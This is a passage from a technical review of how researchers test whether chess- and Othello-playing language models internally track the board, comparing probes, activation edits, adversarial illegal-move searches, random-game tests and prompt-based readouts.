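Othello discs have only two colors, and the most accurate probes were for a model trained on random play. Karvonen tested whether a model trained on human games would also develop an internal representation of the board that a probe could find, and suspected that the weaker results for championship Othello came from too little data. Karvonen trained two chess models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. They receive PGN move text one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters. The 8-layer model makes legal moves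 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer model 99.8%.

PGN records moves in standard algebraic notation, which uses "B" for any bishop, so a prompt ending in "B" cannot single out one of two bishops. The probe classifies every square, whether or not the piece there can move. Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen labeled pieces by whether they belong to the player to move, and used separate probes for White's and Black's turns. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games outside the model's training set and tested them on another 10,000.

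The best probe of the 8-layer model, at layer 6, classified 99.1% of squares correctly. The best probe of the 16-layer model reached 99.6%, but accuracy did not match the smaller model's level until layer 12. Probes of untrained networks scored 75.0% and 74.7%. The larger model spread the calculation of the board state over twice as many layers, although one might expect a deeper network to finish it as early as a shallow one and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

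Karvonen ran the editing test on 5,000 positions. In each one, the procedure finds a piece that the model is about to move and subtracts that piece's direction from the activations, but leaves the PGN text unchanged. The model then produces five moves, and a chess program checks them against both the real board and the board without that piece.

| Model | Legal on the real board (%) | Legal with the piece removed (%) |
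|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |

Without an edit, the model usually outputs a move for the piece missing from the second board. With the edit, its moves mostly fit the second board, even though the text contradicts it. But when Karvonen erased a pawn on c2, the probe's picture of the other pawns also became less distinct. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the smaller model, the success rate was highest, at 85.5%, for a layer in the middle of the network. It was 42.5% for the last layer, about the same as the 41.0% with no edit, and far below that for the first layer, at 7.7%.

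Karvonen also trained a probe for player strength, which no chess notation records. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy on the larger model and 69.3% on an untrained network of the same size. When Karvonen added the probe's "high skill" direction to the model in games that began with 20 random moves, the model's win rate against a chess engine rose from 16.7% to 42.2%. The model had apparently inferred from the random moves that the players were weak and predicted weak moves to match.

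### Squares and whole boards

A probe can classify 99% of squares correctly and still get many whole boards wrong, because each board has 64 squares. At 99.2% accuracy per square, it makes an average of 64 × 0.008 errors per board, or about one error for every two boards. If errors on different squares were independent, it would get the whole board right in 0.992⁶⁴, or about 60%, of positions. If no board had more than one error, that share would be 49%, the lowest possible at this accuracy.

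The share of boards with every square correct could also be well above 60%, since errors tend to occur together. If a probe places a knight on the square it has just left, it gets both that square and the knight's current square wrong. For Karvonen's two models, the share would be 56% and 77% if errors on different squares were independent, but the published scores measure accuracy only on single squares.

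Empty squares also inflate the average accuracy. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, a linear probe of a UCI model was right on 97.0% of all squares, but on 91.8% of those that held a piece or that the probe predicted held one. The gap widened late in the game, when most of the board is empty and easy to classify.

That model learned from the same 16 million Lichess games as Karvonen's, but in UCI. Its probe scored 97.0%, lower than the 99.1% and 99.6% for PGN, as one would expect if piece letters in the text make the board easier to track. However, the UCI probe used the last layer instead of the best one and labeled pieces as black or white instead of "mine" or "yours", and both choices could also have lowered the score.

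### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is trained on correct answers, so it may learn to produce them using little information from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem for probes of grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A typical probe receives the activation vector for a word and predicts its part of speech. If the activations only identify the word, a large enough probe can memorize that "cat" is a noun and "ran" is a verb, and score well even if the model doesn't represent grammar.

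To measure this, they invented the *control task*. Each word gets a random label from the 45 used in the real task, so "cat" might always be 17 and "ran" always 3. The labels have no pattern, so a probe can only memorize them. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and a low value means memorization could explain much of the real score. The table gives results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

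| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe is almost as good at memorizing noise. Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 versus 31.4). The first layer may score higher only because it makes individual words easier to recognize.

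*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, still presents selectivity as a check on high probe scores. The Othello and chess studies instead used untrained networks as their baseline. This baseline measures how much a probe can extract when the network has learned nothing, including what the probe can memorize about individual tokens. On untrained Othello-GPT, a nonlinear probe scored only slightly higher than a linear one (74.6% against 73.3%), which is good evidence that the nonlinear probe did not compute the board by itself.

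Hewitt and Liang's random labels are hard to apply to board games, where each label belongs to a board position rather than a word. *Refit the Probe* (2026) adapts the idea to three simple tracking tasks: whether a count is odd or even, how deeply brackets are nested, and how three objects have been rearranged. As a control, the researchers labeled each sequence with the correct states of a different sequence. The control probes scored within about 0.3 percentage points of what they could achieve from position in the sequence alone, while the real probes scored between 93.8% and 100%. A probe tested on new sequences has little to memorize, so the memorization objection seems weaker for state tracking than for grammar.

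*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes only from the probe, since the activations may contribute too. The paper tests a method that trains a prompt to extract grammar from a language model. The method scored 74.48% on the control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Unlike these trained prompts, the query tokens in chess are ordinary text that no one has optimized.

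### The choice of probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should use the most accurate probe, however complex, rather than restrict themselves to small probes to prevent memorization. In their view, a probe estimates *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. Every probe's estimate is too low on average, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. They call Hewitt and Liang's choice between a model that encodes grammar and a probe that learns it a false dichotomy.

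An awkward consequence of this view, which its proponents acknowledge, is that a model's activations never contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, because processing a text cannot add information to it. In chess, for example, a probe of unlimited power could replay the game from any activations that preserve the moves, so its success would reveal nothing about the model.

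Very simple probes understate how much a model encodes. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that if only the simplest probes count, random vectors and plain word identities almost always appear to encode more grammar than the activations of BERT, a widely used language model. They call this result nonsensical and recommend replacing the single score with a curve of the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity, which shows how much added complexity each gain in accuracy requires.

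Three tests of the same network, Othello-GPT, led to different conclusions depending on the choice of probe and labels. With black and white labels, the linear probe's results suggested that the model barely represented the board, while the nonlinear probe's results suggested that it represented the board well but in a complicated form. The "mine" and "yours" labels then showed that the form was simple.

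One reply is to include the probe's complexity in the measurement. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorizes its answers needs a long description, so it scores poorly even if its accuracy is high.

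Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply to the argument from mutual information with an example. An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can learn the topic only from the plain text. They therefore define information by how much a fixed family of probes, such as all linear ones, can extract. By this definition, processing can add *usable* information. A network that turns a list of moves into a board makes information usable, as decryption does, and a linear probe can measure the result.

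They also propose a better way to use a baseline. Let B be a simple representation, such as the identity of each word, and let R be the activations under study. Conditional probing trains one probe on both together and another on B alone, and takes the difference:

accuracy(B and R) − accuracy(B)

The usual method subtracts the score for the baseline B from the score for the activations R, which penalizes the activations for lacking information that B already supplies. In ELMo, the first layer's lead over the second in a coarse part-of-speech task fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02 once the researchers conditioned on word identity. For chess, B could record the last move to or from each square. That is nearly enough to find the empty squares, so conditioning on B would mainly measure what the network has computed about the pieces. None of the game studies ran this test, but it would correct for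 the empty squares that inflate their scores.

### Information that a model stores but does not use

If a probe passes every control, the model's activations contain the board in an accessible form, but the model's predictions may still depend on something else. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this gap as a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and do not return to the model's own task. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, a probe recovered a property of sentences from a model whose training task did not require that property.

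Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by altering or removing that information, and the evidence is mixed. Belinkov cites a study in which using a probe to guide changes to a model's activations improved its grammar in difficult sentences. In another, removing the information that accurate probes relied on did not always make the model's predictions much worse.

The Othello and chess edits are strong evidence that the models use their board representations, because the new predictions fit one specific altered board. Li, Nye and Andreas had earlier done something similar with the beakers in Alchemy, but they copied activations from another text. However, any large enough change to the activations might stop a model from moving the piece it would otherwise have moved. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) tests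 this possibility on a 12-layer chess model that was trained on UCI moves and uses almost the same tokens as the models of Toshniwal and colleagues.

The researchers again removed the piece that the model predicted would move, and measured how much probability the model gave to tokens that were legal on the altered board. This averaged 88.8% with the edit and 41% without it. They then added random vectors of the same length as the edits. These left the model's top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, whereas the probe's edits changed it almost every time, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit rather than its size.

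Probe accuracy peaked at layers 7 and 8, while edits to the network's representation of the board worked best between layers 3 and 7. The researchers' explanation is that by the later layers the network has already used the board to choose its move. A probe can thus be most accurate where the information it reads no longer has much effect. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* found a weak link between board and prediction in most of its models, but it probed only the last layer.

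Edits also need the right strength. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, give an example in which White has a pawn on e4 and the model puts 76.4% of its probability on moving it. After they erase the pawn from the activations, the model puts 39% on moving the pawn on d2 and 30% on moving the knight on g1. Over 500 games, edits at a suitable strength succeeded 92% of the time, but the range of suitable strengths was narrow and shifted as the game went on. Edits outside this range either did too little or corrupted the rest of the board.

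A successful edit shows that the board can control the predictions, but not that the model always gets its predictions from the board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which a probe had all 64 squares right and the earliest at which the model's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of an Othello game, the top moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe had the full board right, and this became more common toward the end. Few squares are empty by then and many of them are legal moves, so the model may have a shortcut. Edits still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, which suggests that the model uses the board and the shortcut together.

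Researchers sometimes test whether a model uses the information a probe has found by deleting the probe's direction from the activations. *Refit the Probe* disputes that deleting a single direction can show whether the model needs the information, because a new probe trained after the deletion may still find the information elsewhere in the activations.

### How prompt readout fares against the same objections

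Hewitt and Liang's objection does not apply to a plain UCI prompt, because there is no added classifier that could learn chess. Whatever produces the answer is part of the language model. For this reason, Belinkov recommends methods without trained parameters where possible. Researchers still need a baseline. The probe studies report scores for untrained networks, but Toshniwal and colleagues give no baseline for legal answers.

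The objection applies again to RAP, because the language model itself trains on piece letters. The same network learns from both the letters and the moves, so a control task cannot separate what it learned from each.

Prompt readout also removes the need to choose between a simple and a complex probe, but the choice of question similarly affects the measured accuracy. Legal-move accuracy was higher when the prompts named the piece that the player moved than when they named another piece. Neither score is a model's "true" accuracy, just as neither 79.6% nor 98.3% is the "true" accuracy for Othello-GPT. Adding a query token can also change the model's representation of the board, whereas a probe can leave the input unchanged.

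Prompt readout does best on the question of whether the model uses its board representation. A probe may find a board that has no influence on the model's moves, but a prompt measures the prediction itself. If the model got its answer by tracking the board, the board affected its output. However, a correct answer may come from a shortcut instead, as the late Othello positions suggest, and the prompt would not show this.

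Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret, since a model can represent the correct board in its activations and still predict an illegal move. Prompting cannot detect state that the model holds but does not express, but a probe can if the model stores that state in a form the probe can read.

Belinkov adds that researchers must decide in advance which property to look for. This limits both probes and prompts, but it limits prompts more because the model's notation must already be able to express the question. Othello-GPT has no token for a color, and plain UCI has no token for an empty square. A probe needs only labels, so Karvonen could add one for playing strength after training the models. Prompts have the advantage of needing labels only to grade the answers, while a probe also needs them for training.

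Finding where a network represents the board requires a method that looks inside it, because a prompt shows only the final prediction, after all the layers have run. In Othello-GPT, a probe could separate empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention step, in which the network combines information from earlier moves, and 98.9% right after it. Such measurements can lead to an explanation of how the network computes the board. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm for a transformer trained on PGN games.

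### Running both methods on one model

None of the studies discussed so far compares query-token prompts with classifier probes on the same chess model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* comes closest. It reports legal-move scores and board probes for 24 UCI models but does not compare the two piece by piece. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* also uses probes at every layer of a UCI model, and it judges its edits by the model's next-token predictions. In the Alchemy experiments, the classifier and the prompts ran on differently trained versions of BART.

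A direct comparison could use an existing model. A researcher could give a plain UCI model Toshniwal and colleagues' prompts and check what a probe finds on the squares that decide each answer. For a bishop's move, these are the starting square, the destination and the squares between them. Each prompt would then fall into one of four groups.

| | Probe right about these squares | Probe wrong about these squares |
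|---|---|---|
| Legal answer | The model probably tracked them and used them | A lucky guess or a shortcut, or a board in a form that the probe cannot read |
| Illegal answer | A badly learned rule, or a board that the model did not use | The model probably lost track of them |

This test could help explain the blocked-path errors that Toshniwal and colleagues counted. If a probe found the blocking piece in most of those cases, the errors would come from how the model uses its representation of the board, and more training on unusual moves might correct them. If the piece were missing, they would come from how the model tracks the pieces. Probing just before and just after the query token would also test whether an unlikely question changes the model's representation of the board.

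## Tests with adversarial and random games

Toshniwal and colleagues, using prompts, and Karvonen, using probes, tested chess models on games from the same sources as the training games. High accuracy on such games may come from rules of thumb that work in positions people usually reach and fail elsewhere. Researchers have checked for this by comparing how a model continues different games, searching for moves that cause it to fail, and testing it on games made of random legal moves.

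### How a model with no board can score well

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 to show that a legal next move can be weak evidence of a world model. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The game record lists only the column of each move. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

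A model that ignores the record and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 still scores above 99% on a board with 1,000 rows. On a board with n rows, a column can hold from 0 to n discs, so it is full in 1/(n + 1) of all possible states. With 1,000 rows, all seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of states, and in those states any column is a legal answer.

The test fails because many different states allow the same next moves. On a smaller grid with two columns of three rows, for example, the moves 1, 2 put one disc in each column, while 1, 1 puts two discs in the first. Either column is a legal next move in both positions. But playing column 1 twice more is legal only from the first position, so it takes two further moves to tell the positions apart.

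The same thing happens in chess. In the running example, Black's last move was h7h6. If Black had played a7a6 instead, four squares would be different, but White would have exactly the same 36 legal moves in UCI notation. No prompt about White's next move could show which board the model had tracked. The researcher would have to add a white move such as b1c3 and then ask about h7, which has a pawn on one board and is empty on the other. (In SAN, the difference appears immediately, because the bishop's move from c1 to h6 is Bxh6 on one board and Bh6 on the other.)

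The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, implies that some continuation, possibly a long one, separates any two states that don't allow exactly the same futures. Vafa and colleagues also prove that next-token tests would be enough if a model were perfect. A model generates exactly the valid sequences if, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to every legal token and to no illegal one. However, a model that is almost perfect by this measure can still be very wrong about the state, as the Connect-4 example shows.

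### Comparing whole continuations

Vafa and colleagues therefore use two tests that compare longer continuations. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. For example, d2d4 h7h6 e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 reaches the same position as the running example in a different order. They sample continuations from the model after one sequence and check whether the model also accepts them after the other.

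The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states and looks at continuations that are valid after only the first. *Recall* is the share of these that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. *Precision* takes the continuations that the model treats differently after the two sequences and measures what share of them actually distinguish the states. A neural network gives every token some probability, so a token counts as accepted if its probability is above 1%.

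They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each text gives the start and destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. The table gives the models' scores in percent.

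| Training routes | Valid next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

All three models almost always predicted a turn that exists, and a linear probe usually found the current intersection in their activations. Their scores on the longer tests were much lower. For example, the model trained on random walks scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared single turns, but 50% when they compared full continuations.

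These failures had practical effects. The model trained on shortest routes normally gave a valid route 99% of the time, but only 66% of the time when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the valid turn it ranked lowest, and 6% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random walks still gave valid routes 93% of the time with half its turns replaced. It also had a much larger network and about thirty times as many training sequences, so random training routes may not explain the whole difference.

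The same tests gave very different results for the two Othello-GPT models of Li, Hopkins and colleagues. The model trained on random games scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on both distinction measures. The model trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, with 65% precision and 27% recall on distinction. Both models played entirely legal games when they chose every move. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, the championship model completed only 5% of its games legally, while the random-game model completed 97%.

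In Li, Hopkins and colleagues' results, the championship Othello model predicted far more illegal moves than the other model. The next-move test therefore did show a problem, though not how quickly the championship model would fail outside familiar games. Vafa and colleagues overstate the case against existing tests when they say that the two models score about equally on them.

A compression score of 0% also doesn't prove that the championship model fails to represent the board. Its predictions reflect strong players' preferences, which can depend on how a position arose. If a legal move has a probability of 1.1% after one sequence and 0.9% after another, the model accepts it in the first case and rejects it in the second, even if it represents the same board both times. A pair of sequences fails the test if one such difference appears in 30 sampled continuations.

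*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* compares a chess model's activations on different UCI sequences that end in the same board. These activations were more alike than activations from the model's games in general, by more than five standard deviations in some of the deepest layers. However, sequences that reach the same board also tend to share moves and have similar lengths, and the comparison does not control for this. Similar activations also don't guarantee identical sets of legal moves.

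### An opponent that searches for illegal moves

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* uses a test for chess that needs no probability cutoff. Let W(s) be the set of legal continuations after a sequence s, and let m(s) be the continuation the model chooses. The model is *sound* if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s that has at least one legal continuation.

A model is sound if it plays a legal move in every position, which requires less than tracking the whole board. The researchers chose this weaker standard because, in theory, a learner cannot in general recover a whole language from example sequences, but it can learn to produce only valid sequences under reasonable assumptions. A single illegal move disproves soundness, so the researchers built opponents that try to force one.

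They trained 24 models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. All the models use the GPT-2 architecture with 12 layers and Toshniwal and colleagues' tokens. Three of the datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contain 500,000 games from Millionbase (the collection used in 2021), 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from Lichess.

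The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal next tokens after every prefix. The other two each pair one of these objectives with a board probe, which is trained together with the model.

In each test game, the model plays Black and always chooses its most probable move. The opponent plays White and makes only legal moves, starting after ten moves from a training game (counting each player's moves separately). The researchers compared five ways of choosing White's moves:

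- **Illegal-move search** picks the move after which some illegal reply has the highest probability.
- **Probe attack** picks the move after which the board probe has the largest error.
- **Least likely move** picks the legal move that the model considers least probable. This is one of Vafa and colleagues' detours.
- **Random move** picks any legal move.
- **Model's own move** picks the legal move that the model considers most probable, so the model in effect plays both sides with White's errors corrected.

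In the running example, illegal-move search would try each of White's 36 legal moves. If the most probable illegal reply had a probability of 2% after f1b5 and 30% after f1a6, the search would choose f1a6, even though that loses the bishop. If the model still replied legally, the search would start again on the next turn.

Models trained on the three largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but none of the 24 models was sound. The table shows each opponent's success rate, in percent, against two models trained on next-token prediction. In the last three columns, games start from random legal openings instead of openings from training games.

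| White's moves | 10 million random games | Lichess | Lichess, 20 random moves | Lichess, 40 random moves | Lichess, 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move search | 97.2 | about 39 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| Probe attack | 54.1 | about 6 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 24.5 |
| Least likely move | 51.6 | about 7 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 37.4 |
| Random move | 67.3 | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| Model's own move | 17.2 | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |

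The Lichess model looked fairly robust at first, but then failed in 67%, 79% and 86% of games as the random openings got longer. The researchers conclude that it had seemed robust because its strong moves kept games in familiar positions. They did not test ordinary openings of 20 to 60 moves, so the comparison changes both the length and the type of opening. Length alone probably doesn't explain the failures, though, because the model played legally 99.85% of the time across whole ordinary games.

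These rates are lower bounds, since a better search could find more failures. A version of the attack that maximizes the total probability of illegal replies, instead of the single most probable one, succeeded in 48.1% of games against the Lichess model with ordinary openings. The researchers also trained 24 models with the newer LLaMA architecture, and none of them withstood the attacks either.

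### What counts as a failure

The opponent succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or predicts the end of a game that is not over. For the model trained on 10 million random games, illegal-move search forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%.

A false ending is a clear mistake for that model, because its training games all finish according to the rules. On Lichess, 70% of games stop before the rules would end them, often because a player resigns after a blunder. When the Lichess model played against its own moves, 21.2% of games ended with a false ending and only 3.0% with an illegal move. Many of those false endings may have been predicted resignations, which don't show whether the model represents the board correctly. A prompt that ends in a starting square mostly avoids this problem, since the next token should be another square.

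The illegal moves alone are still far more frequent than the test scores would suggest. The model trained on 10 million random games made illegal moves 0.14% of the time on ordinary test games. Its games against illegal-move search lasted about 51 moves after the opening, of which about 26 were the model's. At the ordinary error rate, about 4% of such games would contain an illegal move, but 44.5% did.

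Game length distorts some of the other comparisons. A random opponent succeeded in 10.7% of games against the Lichess model trained on next tokens and in 91.4% against the one trained on full sets of legal tokens, even though a higher share of the second model's moves on test games were legal (99.98% against 99.85%). The second model's games against the random opponent lasted an average of 132 moves after the opening, compared with 50 for the first model, probably because the first model soon gave checkmate.

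The researchers had removed games of more than 150 moves from the training data, and many models failed just past that point. In the paper, illegal moves and false endings account for only 16.7 of the 91.4 percentage points, so most of the rest probably came from games that ran past the limit. The researchers take the failure as evidence that the models lack an abstract board independent of game length. But GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, and the vectors for later positions had received no training, so even a model with a perfect board could fail there. Some of the LLaMA models, which encode position differently, kept making legal moves past 150.

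The researchers sorted failures into seven categories. Only two, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly suggest that the model had the board wrong. The most common categories included trying to move a piece that had no legal move and breaking a more complex rule, such as jumping over a piece. Like Toshniwal and colleagues' blocked-path and check errors, these do not have a single clear cause. They also do not follow from the complexity result about chess in UCI, which concerns games of unlimited length, whereas illegal-move search needed only about 21 moves after the opening, on average, against the next-token model trained on 500,000 random games.

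### Whether the probe's board affects the moves

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* concludes that the boards found by probes have no causal role in next-token prediction in most of its models. One reason is that the probe attack succeeded less often than random moves against both models in the table. The attack lowered the probe's accuracy well below its level on ordinary games, but the model often still made legal moves.

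Training the probe with the model did not help either. On Lichess games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% to essentially 100%, but the share of legal moves barely changed, from 99.85% to 99.83%. The search for illegal moves succeeded in about 35% of games, down from 39%. The model made about as many illegal moves as before, even though an almost perfect board could be read from its last layer.

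The researchers also checked whether the illegal moves that the probe attack produced would be legal on the probe's board. The table's caption defines the resulting figures as the share of these moves that would be *legal* there, while the body text defines them as the share that would be *illegal*. Only the caption's definition fits the researchers' argument. Under that definition, the figure for the next-token Lichess model is 19.3%, so about four out of five of these moves were illegal even on the probe's board, and misleading the probe cannot explain them.

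For their last argument, the researchers compared two gradients, one for the probe's error and one for the next-token error. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase that error most. The average cosine of the angle between them was between 0 and 0.034, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The researchers infer that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activations.

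This inference is weak, because nearly perpendicular directions are normal in a space with many dimensions. The activation vectors have 768 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in such a space averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. Unrelated gradients would give this result, but gradients can be unrelated even when a model uses its board to rule out illegal moves. In the running example, the next-token error depends mostly on why White moved the bishop rather than another piece, while the probe's error depends on the squares where its predictions are uncertain.

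A larger problem is that all of this evidence comes from the last layer, where a board may no longer be useful. The model scores the next token by taking weighted sums of the last layer's activations, after rescaling them. Weighted sums of what is on each square cannot determine which pieces can move. Suppose that either a bishop or a rook stands on f1 and that only e1 and e2 might be empty. The bishop can move only if e2 is empty, and the rook only if e1 is. A weighted sum would have to give e2 more weight than e1 for the bishop and less for the rook, but its weights are the same for both. The network must therefore combine such facts before the final step.

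This explanation fits the results of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, where edits to the model's internal board worked best well before the last layer of a UCI model of the same depth and width. A board in a middle layer can affect the prediction even if a copy in the last layer does not.

The probe attack also maximizes the total error over all 64 squares, so it may produce a mistake about a pawn that doesn't affect the model's next move. A better test would attack a probe of a middle layer and count only errors on the squares that determine whether the model's preferred move is legal. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, in these models, the board a linear probe finds in the last layer has little influence on the next token.

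### Exact boards from random games

A drop in legal moves on unusual games could come from poor tracking of the board, a poor grasp of the rules or learned strategy. Training a network to output the board rules out the last two causes, because the network never has to choose a move. Walker and Lyons trained their networks this way on human games from Lichess.

Walker and Lyons tested each network on 10,000 human games it had not been trained on and 10,000 games of random legal moves. The random games averaged 328 moves, compared with 69 for the human games. For a fairer comparison, Walker and Lyons also cut each random game to the length of one of the human games. The table shows how often, in percent, their largest networks (35 to 43 million parameters) got every part of the state right. The state includes the two move counters at the end of a FEN description, except in the last column.

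| Network | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Random games, full length | Full length, without counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 | 81.10 |
| SLiCE (recurrent) | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 | 84.64 |
| Mamba-3 (recurrent) | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 | 92.01 |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 | 87.43 |

The four networks' error rates differ by at most 0.04 percentage points on human games and by up to 2.4 points on random games cut to the same lengths. The transformer's error rate is about 65 times as high on the random games as on the human ones. The networks got every position right in 99.0% to 99.8% of human games and 73.6% to 89.4% of random games.

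All 1,968 different moves in the random games also occur in the training games, so unfamiliar tokens cannot explain the drop. The order of the moves and the positions they lead to are new. Memorized openings do not explain the high scores on human games either. About 17% of the test prefixes also occurred in training, but the scores were still at least 99.93% without them. The networks had learned a method that works on new human games and is less reliable when pieces move in ways that people seldom choose.

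The full-length random games combine this problem with two others, counter errors and unusual game length. Gated DeltaNet came second on the shortened games but last on the full ones, largely because it got both counters right only 65.9% of the time. Counter errors don't affect the answer to a prompt about where a bishop can go. All four networks also got worse as games went on. Between moves 320 and 340 of the random games, they had the exact state right between 1% and 46% of the time, and after 500 moves they almost never did. Few human games last that long, so those scores mostly measure how well a network handles unusual lengths.

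These networks were trained with state labels, so the results do not transfer directly to models trained on next-token prediction. They do strengthen the case for testing on random games, because they show that even a network trained to report the board can look nearly perfect on human games and make many more errors on random ones. Walker and Lyons trained one final version of each network, so small differences between architectures could also be due to chance in training.

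### Choosing better prompts

For prompt readout, the easiest change is to add prefixes of random legal moves, matched in length to the human games. Researchers should report scores on the two sets separately, because random prefixes test the stronger claim that the model has learned a method that works for any legal game. A model that does well only on human prefixes has not learned such a method, though it may still track the board in most games people play.

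The choice of query matters as much as the prefix. Toshniwal and colleagues' models were less accurate when the prompt named a piece that the player had not moved, and a random prefix has no well-chosen next move. A researcher can instead ask about every piece that has a legal move, including pawns, which the 2021 tests left out. In the running example, this takes 13 prompts, and White's 36 legal moves are the correct answers. The researcher can then count how many positions the model gets entirely right, as well as how many prompts.

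Some differences between boards affect only the other player's moves, as with h7h6 and a7a6, so the researcher also needs to query that player's pieces. Pairs of move orders that lead to the same position are another useful test. After either order of the running example, the query f1 should give the same five squares. If the model accepts g2 after only one order, its answer depends on something other than the position.

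Vafa and colleagues' proof requires a model to accept every legal token and reject every illegal one, which is the reason to score the whole set of answers. R-precision comes close to doing this and needs no cutoff, but models trained on human games assign more probability to good moves, which lowers their score.

Training on random games removes most of that preference without showing the model the board. Training on full sets of legal tokens removes it too, but like RAP, it adds information about the board that is not explicit in the moves.

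A researcher could also adapt illegal-move search to prompts by choosing the legal moves after which some query gives the most probability to an illegal square. This would find failures that random games miss, but it would take more computing time. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, illegal-move search took about 29 seconds per game on one high-end graphics card, while random moves took less than one second. The search's success rate would measure how easily an opponent can find a gap in the model's tracking. Estimating how often the model fails in ordinary use would still require a random sample of ordinary games.

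## Tests of general-purpose models through chess notation

The chess models discussed so far each learned from game records in a single notation. A general-purpose model's training text contains games in several notations, along with chess books and forum discussions. A researcher can also question it in plain English, without the limits of UCI, and can ask about castling rights or an empty square as easily as about a bishop's moves. But wrong answers are harder to interpret, because a model may represent the board correctly and still fail to answer in the requested format.

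### The ending-square prompt in BIG-bench

The ending-square prompt of Toshniwal and colleagues became a task in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, illustrate it with this prompt:

`f2f4 d7d5 g1`

The correct answers are h3 and f3, because White's knight is on g1 and the only other square it could reach, e2, holds one of White's own pawns. A general-purpose model can reply with any text, so a program searches the reply for a square in the expected form and checks whether that square is correct.

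Feng and colleagues used the task to test their own model, ChessGPT (a different system from Karvonen's Chess-GPT). They made ChessGPT-Base by further training RedPajama, a general-purpose model with 2.8 billion parameters, on chess games, puzzles, books, blogs and forum posts. They then trained ChessGPT-Base on conversations to make ChessGPT-Chat. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with RedPajama and another general-purpose model, LLaMA-7B, for comparison.

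| Games | LLaMA-7B | RedPajama | ChessGPT-Base | ChessGPT-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, short | 29.5 | 23.2 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Real, medium | 39.3 | 38.2 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
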